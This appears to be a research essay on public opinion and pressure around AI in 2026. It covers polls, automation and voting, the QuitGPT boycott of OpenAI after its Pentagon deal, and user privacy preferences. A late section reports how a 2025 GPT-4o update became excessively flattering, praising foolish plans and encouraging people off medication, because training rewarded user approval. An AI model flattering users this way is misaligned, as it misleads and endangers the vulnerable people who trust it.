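Martin Bauer, a social psychologist who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compares public resistance to technology with physical pain. Pain alerts the body to a problem and directs attention to it, but is a poor guide to the cause or the cure. On this view, engineers who dismiss protesters as ignorant ignore useful information.

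### Stopping and redesigning

Five governments halted modified crops simply by withholding their approval, without having to agree on what a safe crop would look like. Getting a product redesigned is much harder, because somebody has to say what must change, find a way to test for it and give an agency the power to refuse products that fail. For drugs, all of this was within reach in 1962. Doctors had been running controlled trials since the 1940s, the FDA already existed and a bill was before Congress. People also wanted new medicines, so nobody seriously proposed to ban them. Congress was in a similar position when it acted on car safety in 1966.

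Opposition can even prevent the research that would show whether a technology is safe. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives the example of a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits roughly a thousand times larger by mid-century. Governments hold back because they don't know enough about the risks, and they don't know enough partly because most climate scientists and some environmental groups oppose the experiments.

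Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises that case along with nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each, people held back from a technology they had strong reasons to use. A companion list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that the countries that resisted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. These cases show that people sometimes turn down a profitable technology, but they can't show how often, because AI Impacts went looking for refusals.

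Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks that alarm usually produces bad law. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026, *Harvard Journal on Legislation*) describes a cycle, recurring from the printing press through elevators to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology soon go out of date and that large companies shape them to keep out competitors. He argues that judges can instead apply general rules on fraud, negligence and contracts to new technologies, and he would make new laws "rare, modest, and general".

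Europe's rules on modified crops illustrate Dickinson's worry well. Thalidomide is a serious problem for his argument, because general law did little to prevent the disaster and was slow to respond. The criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff ended in 1970 without a verdict. American babies escaped mainly because a specialised agency could keep a drug off the market before it had hurt anyone there. The 1962 US drug law has also lasted well, perhaps because it specified what companies had to prove and let scientists work out how.

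Harrison drew mostly on Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops to judge whether protesters could get the United States to pause the most advanced AI development. He thought in 2023 that small groups could succeed, since the European campaigners had won attention with stunts such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. But Green ministers supported those campaigners, and he could find few politicians who favoured an AI pause. He also expected boycotts to work less well on AI companies than on seed companies, because AI developers care less about short-term profit. A European country could ban a crop on its own, whereas a lasting halt to AI might need an international agreement. Harrison consulted six historians about the crops but spent only about ten hours on the lessons for AI, and was less confident of them.

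## What worries people about AI, and does fear for jobs become a demand for safety?

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI and want stricter rules for it. This concern can make AI safer only if it is strong enough to change how people vote and the resulting rules deal with the dangerous systems. Fear of losing work may bring AI into elections, since people already vote on the economy. But a safe AI can take a job as easily as an unsafe one, so a government could calm that fear without making AI safer.

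### What Americans said in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Fifty-two per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Eighty-six per cent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were against.

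The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

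People worry about more than human survival when they think about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in two rounds on how they expected AI to affect 13 areas of life over ten years. More people expected harm than benefit in every area except medical research. Privacy was the most common worry, with 69 per cent expecting harm, followed by children's safety online (61 per cent) and jobs (58 per cent). An official responding to the most common worry might therefore start with data protection, which would do little to stop an AI agent from escaping control.

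### How opinion has moved, and where people worry less

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. But Gallup, which offered people the option of "equal amounts of harm and good", found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025.

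Worry then rose again. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds*, 2026). Opinion on jobs moved even further, with 70 per cent of the 1,397 adults polled saying AI would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds*, 2026). By September the share expecting more harm than good was 53 per cent, so the rise had stopped, at least for a while.

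Comparing different pollsters is riskier. In September 2026, AP-NORC put the share who thought AI was developing too fast at 64 per cent, while another poll put it at about half of registered voters. That gap is nearly as large as the 15-point rise since 2023, when Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* put the figure at 49 per cent of Americans, so the apparent rise may not reflect a real change in opinion.

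People in many other countries worry less about AI than Americans do. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

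This pattern supports the optimists' case in one respect, because the most worried public lives in the country with the leading AI companies. But those companies can also use it to argue against rules, since Chinese developers apparently face much less public pressure at home.

### Why agreement may not move a politician

People can tell a pollster that AI needs safety standards without caring enough to change their vote, so a politician can lose votes by backing standards that most people support. Suppose that, of 1,000 voters, 860 support the standards and 90 oppose them, as in the Quinnipiac poll. If one supporter in 50 would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the standards gains about 17 votes. If a third of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because they work for AI companies or own shares in them, the politician loses 30.

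AI was a weak issue by this test before the midterm elections of November 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. The sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI safety, so it had no reason to want AI to rank last. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list. AP-NORC also found living costs and the economy well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

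Lists like these may understate AI's influence, though, because a bookkeeper who expects software to replace her will probably tick "the economy" or "jobs" rather than "AI". If AI causes layoffs, it could decide elections even if it never ranks high as a separate item. This is the best reason to think that fear for jobs could make AI a salient issue for voters, which fear for human survival has not yet done.

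Many people expect AI to harm other people's jobs but not their own. In spring 2026, 29 per cent of Annenberg's respondents worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, half the share who later expected harm to jobs in general. But 30 per cent of the sample weren't working, so the figure among those with jobs was about 41 per cent. In an earlier survey by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), most Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The two surveys asked different questions, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't prove that the gap between general and personal worry has narrowed.

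### How the question changes the answer

Offering a middle option makes a large difference to poll results. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in daily life, and 53 per cent said harm. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country and let respondents say that the good and bad would be equal. Thirty-five per cent chose that answer, while 39 per cent expected a negative effect and 18 per cent a positive one. Some of the difference comes from asking about the country instead of daily life, but the Quinnipiac result alone doesn't show how many people are undecided or see both sides.

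The choices a poll offers affect answers about policy just as much. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow development down. Someone who prefers slowing down may well agree to a pause if a poll offers nothing milder. Campaigners can therefore truthfully say that most people support a pause, even though fewer than a third chose one when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown.

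*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (Demand Progress, 2025), a survey for another campaign group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. It is almost impossible to answer no, since nearly everything could be used dangerously, so it is surprising that only 63 per cent said yes. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette that asked a clearer question. The poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and strategy, and 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed building it.

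Many people don't have a settled view of AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. Majorities favour caution however pollsters phrase the question, so the direction of opinion is fairly certain, but its strength is much less certain.

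### Robots and votes

Economists and political scientists have studied an earlier wave of automation, the industrial robot, to find out whether workers who lose out change their votes. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, examined the 2016 US presidential election. They measured how far each local labour market was exposed to new robots with the formula

$$\text{exposure}_j = \sum_i l_{ij}\,\frac{R_{i,2015}-R_{i,2011}}{L_{i,2011}}.$$

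Here *l* is the share of area *j*'s workers who were in industry *i* in 2011, *R* is the number of robots in that industry nationwide, and *L* is the industry's workforce in thousands. If half an area's workers made cars, and carmakers nationwide added four robots per thousand workers while other industries added none, the area's exposure would be 2.

Frey and colleagues then compared exposure to robots with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to Donald Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than a county at the 25th. Counties more exposed to robots also tend to differ in other ways, such as having fewer graduates. When the researchers controlled for these differences and compared only counties within the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

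Some other local misfortune could still have brought both robots and Trump voters. In their preferred estimate, Frey and colleagues therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from its industries in 1980, long before either arrived. The gap was roughly 0.9 points. By this estimate, Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots had not increased after 2011. A second version, which used robot adoption in Europe, was too imprecise to be useful once they included every control.

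The claim about the election makes the effect sound larger than it was. Trump won each of those three states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the outcome. The study also can't show that these voters wanted fewer robots. Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate who acknowledged automation as a problem, and voters in the exposed counties moved away from her.

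Europe looks similar. In *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) combined district election results and voter surveys from 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to robots by the industries it had specialised in before robots came into use. In later work on 13 countries, they estimated each person's exposure to automation from their characteristics and local labour market. People who were more exposed were more likely to vote for the radical right and, to a smaller extent, the radical left (PsyPost, *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*).

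Colantone saw one hopeful difference between robots and foreign competition. Imports had ruined whole industrial districts, he said in an article from Bocconi University, but firms that buy robots tend to succeed, and governments could use some of those firms' earnings to help people who lose out.

### Who gets the blame

Workers whom automation threatens often turn against foreigners. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2021) used a large 2016 American survey to compare people's views with an estimate of how easily computers could do their jobs. Wu allowed for party, education, income, ethnic prejudice and other influences. People whose jobs computers could certainly do had odds of taking a tougher position on immigration about 1.6 times as high as people whose jobs computers couldn't do at all. For trade agreements, the odds were about 1.4 times as high. The pattern also held among people whose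 work faces little foreign competition, who have less reason to fear imports.

The same survey included an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. In a poll from the same year that raised the subject directly, two thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within 50 years.

Politicians have good reasons to talk about imports rather than automation. Wu points out that a tariff or a border wall is easy to explain, while hardly anyone wants to give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) add that nationalist voters are united against foreign goods but divided about automation, because machines at home make the country more self-sufficient even as they destroy factory jobs.

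Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, told people about automation in three experiments. This did not make them less hostile to globalisation or more willing to support preparing workers for automation, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). The result suggests that not having heard about automation isn't the only reason people blame foreigners. Zhang told Axios in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) that economic anxiety may not have been the main reason people supported Trump.

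Zhang and Anil Menon ran a similar experiment about AI in March 2024, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read nothing about timing. Taken together, the warnings made people more concerned about unemployment, but an early date generally worried them no more than a late one. None of the warnings changed people's support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

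Other researchers have found that fear does change what people want. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) describes an experiment in which workers who feared automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) separates policies that compensate workers from "protectionist" ones that hold the technology back. Most people in its Spanish survey liked new technology at work. Those who were concerned about it wanted to slow it down, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation.

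Using AI can also make people less willing to restrict it. In the experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who got help from generative AI did not feel more at risk of losing their jobs. They became more positive about the technology and less keen to limit it, though more supportive of progressive social policy.

The experiments of Zhang and Menon may have changed so little, while whole regions shifted their votes, because reading a warning on a screen affects people less than losing a job. Most of the evidence dates from before AI became a serious competitor for office work. By 2026 at least some of the anger was directed at the industry itself. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between February–March and June–July, although expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed. Data centres,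 like imported cars, are visible, and politicians can promise to block them.

### What frightened workers want, and what safety needs

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*. A self-driving truck that never crashed would threaten his job more than an unreliable one, which would need a human in the cab for years.

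The same is true of much office work. A law firm keeps junior lawyers partly because AI invents cases. If developers fixed that, the firm could manage with fewer people, so progress on safety can speed up job losses. A system can also be dangerous without threatening anyone's job, for instance if a criminal uses it to design a weapon, or if it escapes from a laboratory that never put it on sale.

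When politicians discuss AI and work in parliament, they mostly propose spreading AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to sort about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work. Of the responses proposed in those speeches, 55.2 per cent were about investing in AI and encouraging its use, 21.8 per cent about regulating or restricting it, 20.6 per cent about training, and 2.3 per cent about compensating workers. Radical-right parties, which had gained votes in places exposed to robots, mostly sided with business and argued for faster adoption. Radical-left parties argued most clearly for restriction.

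The 21.8 per cent includes limits on electronic surveillance of staff, a say for workers over the software that manages them, and taxes on robots, so even that figure does not measure interest in safety. The table sorts some common demands by what they would probably achieve. These judgements are rough, and much would depend on how a law was written.

| Demand | Effect on workers | Effect on dangerous AI |
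|---|---|---|
| Income support or shorter hours | Softens the loss of a job | None |
| Retraining | Helps those who can move to other work | None |
| A tax on replacing workers with AI | Slows replacement | Small, by reducing the developers' revenue |
| A person must approve important decisions | Keeps some jobs | Useful if that person can understand and overrule the system |
| Independent tests before release | Little, apart from some delay | Catches the dangers that tests can detect |
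| Better security against theft of models | None | Keeps powerful systems from criminals and hostile states |
| A pause on developing stronger systems | Protects jobs that only later systems could do | Large while it lasts, if everybody obeys |

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 shows that workers can win job protections without making AI safer. The writers' contract bars studios from crediting AI as an author or forcing writers to use it. This limited how studios could use AI, but it gave AI companies no reason to test or secure their models.

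### Can the two fears form one coalition?

If eight in ten adults want the government to protect workers and eight in ten want it to keep AI under human control, at least six in ten must want both. Labow also found that Democrats and Republicans supported each aim at similar rates, which is rare for an economic question in the United States. People in both groups distrust the same companies, so they don't need to agree on which fear matters most to support the same candidate.

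Campaigners against future AI catastrophe and campaigners against present harms have sometimes worried that the other cause would draw public attention away from theirs. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports an experiment that makes this less likely. Researchers showed more than 10,000 people different stories about AI. Stories of future catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not distract them from present harms such as job losses, bias and disinformation, which still worried them more. A safety campaign that joins a campaign about jobs can therefore expect to gain supporters without taking any from the jobs campaign, though it will probably be the junior partner.

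Public anger about one problem can get a rule about another passed. The thalidomide scandal, for example, helped pass the rule that drug companies must prove their medicines work. Anger over layoffs might likewise help pass a requirement for independent tests of AI, if someone has already written it into a jobs bill.

Self-driving trucks show the promise and limits of an alliance between people who fear for jobs and people who want safety. In 2023 the Teamsters union backed a California bill to require a trained human in heavy autonomous trucks, arguing that it would protect both safety and jobs. The governor vetoed it. As long as the trucks are less reliable than a good driver, both arguments support the rule. If the trucks become safer than human drivers, only the jobs argument remains, and anyone who cared only about road deaths would have to oppose it.

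The allies might stay together longer over the most dangerous systems, because slower development would give workers time to adapt and researchers time to learn how to control AI. But workers mainly need companies to deploy AI more slowly, and a rule about deployment wouldn't cover a system that a developer uses only to build its successor. That would require a rule about development, which someone whose employer has just bought a chatbot is less likely to support.

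Companies and governments could also split the coalition by giving workers what they want as cheaply as possible. An AI company, for example, would probably rather pay into a retraining fund than let outsiders delay its next model. Partisanship also threatens the coalition. If restricting AI becomes a cause of the left, as it largely is in the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, many of the Republicans who now want AI kept under human control may lose interest.

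Money might not easily satisfy workers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. Most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even for 120 per cent of it. About a quarter valued their work mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest cared most about its purpose, their colleagues or their status. When people in the latter group expected AI to damage their own industry, their belief that the political system was "rigged" rose more steeply than it did among those who worked mainly for pay and benefits.

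The survey can't establish that AI caused this distrust, since pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians. But if Jacobs is right about what people value in work, many of them would still want limits on AI even if they received financial compensation. They could then ally with people who fear something worse, but they might equally vote for whoever promised to tear down the political system, as many workers did after robots arrived.

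## Do worried people and firms choose safer AI?

By June 2026, more than a billion people a month were using ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate that people opened six leading chatbots 76 billion times that September, 37 per cent more than a year earlier. Most Americans polled that same month said AI was developing too fast.

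People who worry about AI but keep using it may still be sincere. One worried person gains almost nothing by giving up a chatbot, and many people use AI because their employer expects it. A fairer test is whether worried people choose the more responsible of two products that do the same job. Early in 2026, ChatGPT's users had an unusually clear chance to make that choice.

### The QuitGPT boycott

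QuitGPT, an online campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began over politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. In February the organisers said more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel, but TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called the number difficult to verify.

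The campaign grew much larger because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" or lose its contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

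According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control, and not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI argued that these protections were stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier contract because the models would run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's filters and with its security-cleared engineers involved. Critics replied that much of the wording only restated existing law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the contract mentioned only "private information", which left out the location records, browsing histories and financial details that anyone can buy from data brokers.

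Users reacted the next day, a Saturday, when US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from Friday's level, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, a post for the app-data company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose 775 per cent. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. More than 1.5 million people took part in the QuitGPT boycott, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), though taking part could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to sharing a post.

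On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published new clauses that barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covered data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a further agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". When Axios reported the changes, nobody had formally signed them.

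Closing the data-broker gap was a real improvement on paper, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that officials describe as a by-product. The new clauses also did not address autonomous weapons, the campaign's other main complaint. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

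Customers weren't the only influence on the changes either. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's employees had publicly questioned the deal, and Altman wrote his explanation for them before he posted it. OpenAI had reason to listen to them, since AI researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers. The Pentagon also had a reason to agree, since an official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance.

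### How much of the change lasted

The jump in uninstalls sounds more damaging than it was. Sensor Tower published the percentage increase but not the number of people who uninstalled the app. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, perhaps partly because people work less at weekends, but Lee found that they were only 2 per cent below the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error" in OpenAI's business. Even if all 1.5 million people in the campaign had left for good, OpenAI would have lost about 0.15 per cent of a billion monthly users.

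Claude's gains were large relative to its size, but measures differ on how long they lasted. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracks how many people open each of seven apps each day. Statcounter, a web-traffic company, counts how often a chatbot sends people to another website. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reports Statcounter's figures for the spring, and Belfiore's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* (2026) reports those for the autumn. Epoch AI, a research group, and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

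| Measure | Before the boycott | March 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of daily app users (Apptopia) | About 4% in February | 10% | No comparable figure |
| Claude's share of visits that chatbots send to websites (Statcounter) | 0.92% in January | 2.91% | 2.66% in April, 0.95% in September |
| US adults who used Claude in the past week (Epoch AI) | No survey | 3.0%, then 4.4% | 4.3% in early April |
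| ChatGPT's share of daily app users (Apptopia) | Almost 52% in September 2025 | 38.7% | No comparable figure |
| ChatGPT's share of visits that chatbots send to websites (Statcounter) | Over 84% in spring 2025 | Falling | 76.85% in April, 80.48% in September |

Statcounter's figures suggest that Claude had lost its gains by September, but they leave out people who use a chatbot without clicking through to a website, such as programmers, who are some of Claude's most committed customers. The Epoch and Ipsos surveys are more representative, but they began only after the boycott had started, and each included no more than about 90 Claude users. The upward trend was barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant if Epoch had corrected for the number of services it tested.

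ChatGPT had no lasting slump in use. Graphite, the marketing firm behind the estimate of 76 billion sessions, estimates that use was largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then climbed to a record in September. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people of all ages sent more messages in the first quarter, which included the first month of the boycott. People could also join the protest by downloading Claude while still using ChatGPT.

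### Other reasons to switch

Claude was already rising in the App Store rankings before the Pentagon dispute. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd before the ads appeared and stayed in the top ten afterwards. Anthropic had also just released a tool for importing the information another chatbot had stored about a user, which made switching easier. The dispute itself gave Claude a lot of free publicity, and many people who downloaded it that weekend may simply have been hearing about it for the first time.

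ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, according to Nolan (2026), *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent, helped by a better model and a popular image generator. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent, although it had praised Hitler in July 2025. Grok's growth suggests that customers were not mainly looking for the most carefully built system.

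ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from about 52 per cent in September to 42 per cent in February, or 2 percentage points a month, and then by about 3 points in March. So the boycott and everything else that happened in March reduced its share by perhaps 1 point more than the existing trend would have. This rough estimate combines figures from two publications that may not have measured quite the same thing.

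According to Euronews (2026), the QuitGPT campaign objected to killer robots and mass surveillance, and it recommended Gemini and Claude along with smaller services that it considered more private. These complaints also had little to do with unsafe AI in the sense of accidents or extinction, since a technically reliable model can still serve a surveillance programme. The people who left were judging what OpenAI had agreed to let a customer do. They could punish that decision because they had read about it in the news, whereas they wouldn't have known about a hidden fault in the model.

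In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI over its dangers. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he worries about engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. He wants people to avoid generative AI until developers can make their systems trustworthy.

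ChatGPT had its busiest month on record that September. One essay is a weak test of what a large campaign could do, but Marcus was asking people to give up much more than QuitGPT had. QuitGPT's supporters could switch to Claude in a few minutes and keep doing their work, much as shoppers in the 1970s could buy a different deodorant. People who boycott all generative AI have no similar substitute.

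### What users say they would pay for

A choice experiment can separate buyers' reasons that are hard to tell apart in the market. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Six times, each respondent chose between two imaginary subscription plans or rejected both. Zou randomly varied the plans' monthly price, whether humans might read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each choice was based on a task that the respondent used AI for.

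To turn the choices into money, Zou assumed that the appeal of a plan is a weighted sum of its features,

$$V = \beta_{\text{review}}\,\text{Review} + \beta_{\text{train}}\,\text{Train} + \beta_{\text{ads}}\,\text{Ads} + \beta_{\text{price}}\,\text{Price},$$

and that people choose plan A over plan B with probability

$$\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}.$$

The method finds the weights that best fit everyone's choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the discount that would make up for that feature. For human review, that discount was $11.20 a month, so people would be evenly split, on average, between a $20 plan with human review and a $31.20 plan without it. They would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and only $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

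People would probably spend less than these amounts in practice. The amounts total $20.63 a month, slightly more than the standard ChatGPT subscription, yet only 18 per cent of the respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance explains part of the gap. More than 80 per cent worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on them. Those who did know had adopted more protective measures, such as deleting their history. Price was also the most common main reason for choosing a plan, at 38 per cent of choices.

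The experiment did not measure demand for safer models. It offered no plan that had passed an independent test, made fewer dangerous mistakes or was less likely to help a terrorist. All three features concerned the user's own privacy or the honesty of the answers they received, so buyers had a selfish reason to want them. As the earlier example of a $20 safety measure showed, people may refuse to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. An experiment could easily test this by adding a feature such as "independent experts found no serious risk to the public" and measuring how much people would pay for it.

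The strongest preference in the results, for a promise that no human will ever read customers' conversations, could even make AI more dangerous. Companies use human reviewers partly to catch people who are planning violence or trying to build weapons. A company that made this promise would gain business but lose one way of noticing an attack. It might replace the reviewers with software, in which case the danger would depend largely on how well the software worked.

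Zou also asked users which companies they trusted. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 per cent trusted Claude more. Among those who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66 per cent did. But 58 per cent of AI users relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7 per cent on Claude. Many people who knew Claude had never tried it, and non-users trusted it much less than users did, so people may come to trust a product by using it rather than choose it because they trust it. Zou's employer, Profound, sells companies data about how chatbots describe them.

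### When users wanted the flatterer back

Within a few months in 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o pushed the company both toward and away from safer AI. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering. It praised foolish business plans and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

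OpenAI explained afterwards that users' approval had helped cause the problem, so the episode is weaker evidence of self-correction than it first appears. The company had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the test results looked good. Users liked the flattering answers individually and objected to the flattery only when they saw examples side by side.

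On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from the app. Many users were distraught. Some said they had lost a friend, others complained the new model was cold, and plenty just wanted a tool they were used to. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. Families later sued OpenAI over deaths they blamed partly on GPT-4o.

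OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to the company, only about 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. A small share of a very large customer base had kept a riskier product available for six months. These users were probably among those its flattery could hurt most, and they were also the most willing to complain and pay. OpenAI responded to them about as quickly as it would later respond to the QuitGPT boycott, so a company can respond to its customers without becoming safer.

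### What business customers want

A company that buys AI has more reason than a private user to worry about mistakes, and it has the resources to test competing models before choosing one. Buyer pressure should therefore be most likely to make AI safer in the business market. Daniela Amodei's claim that businesses prefer Claude for its guardrails is consistent with this.

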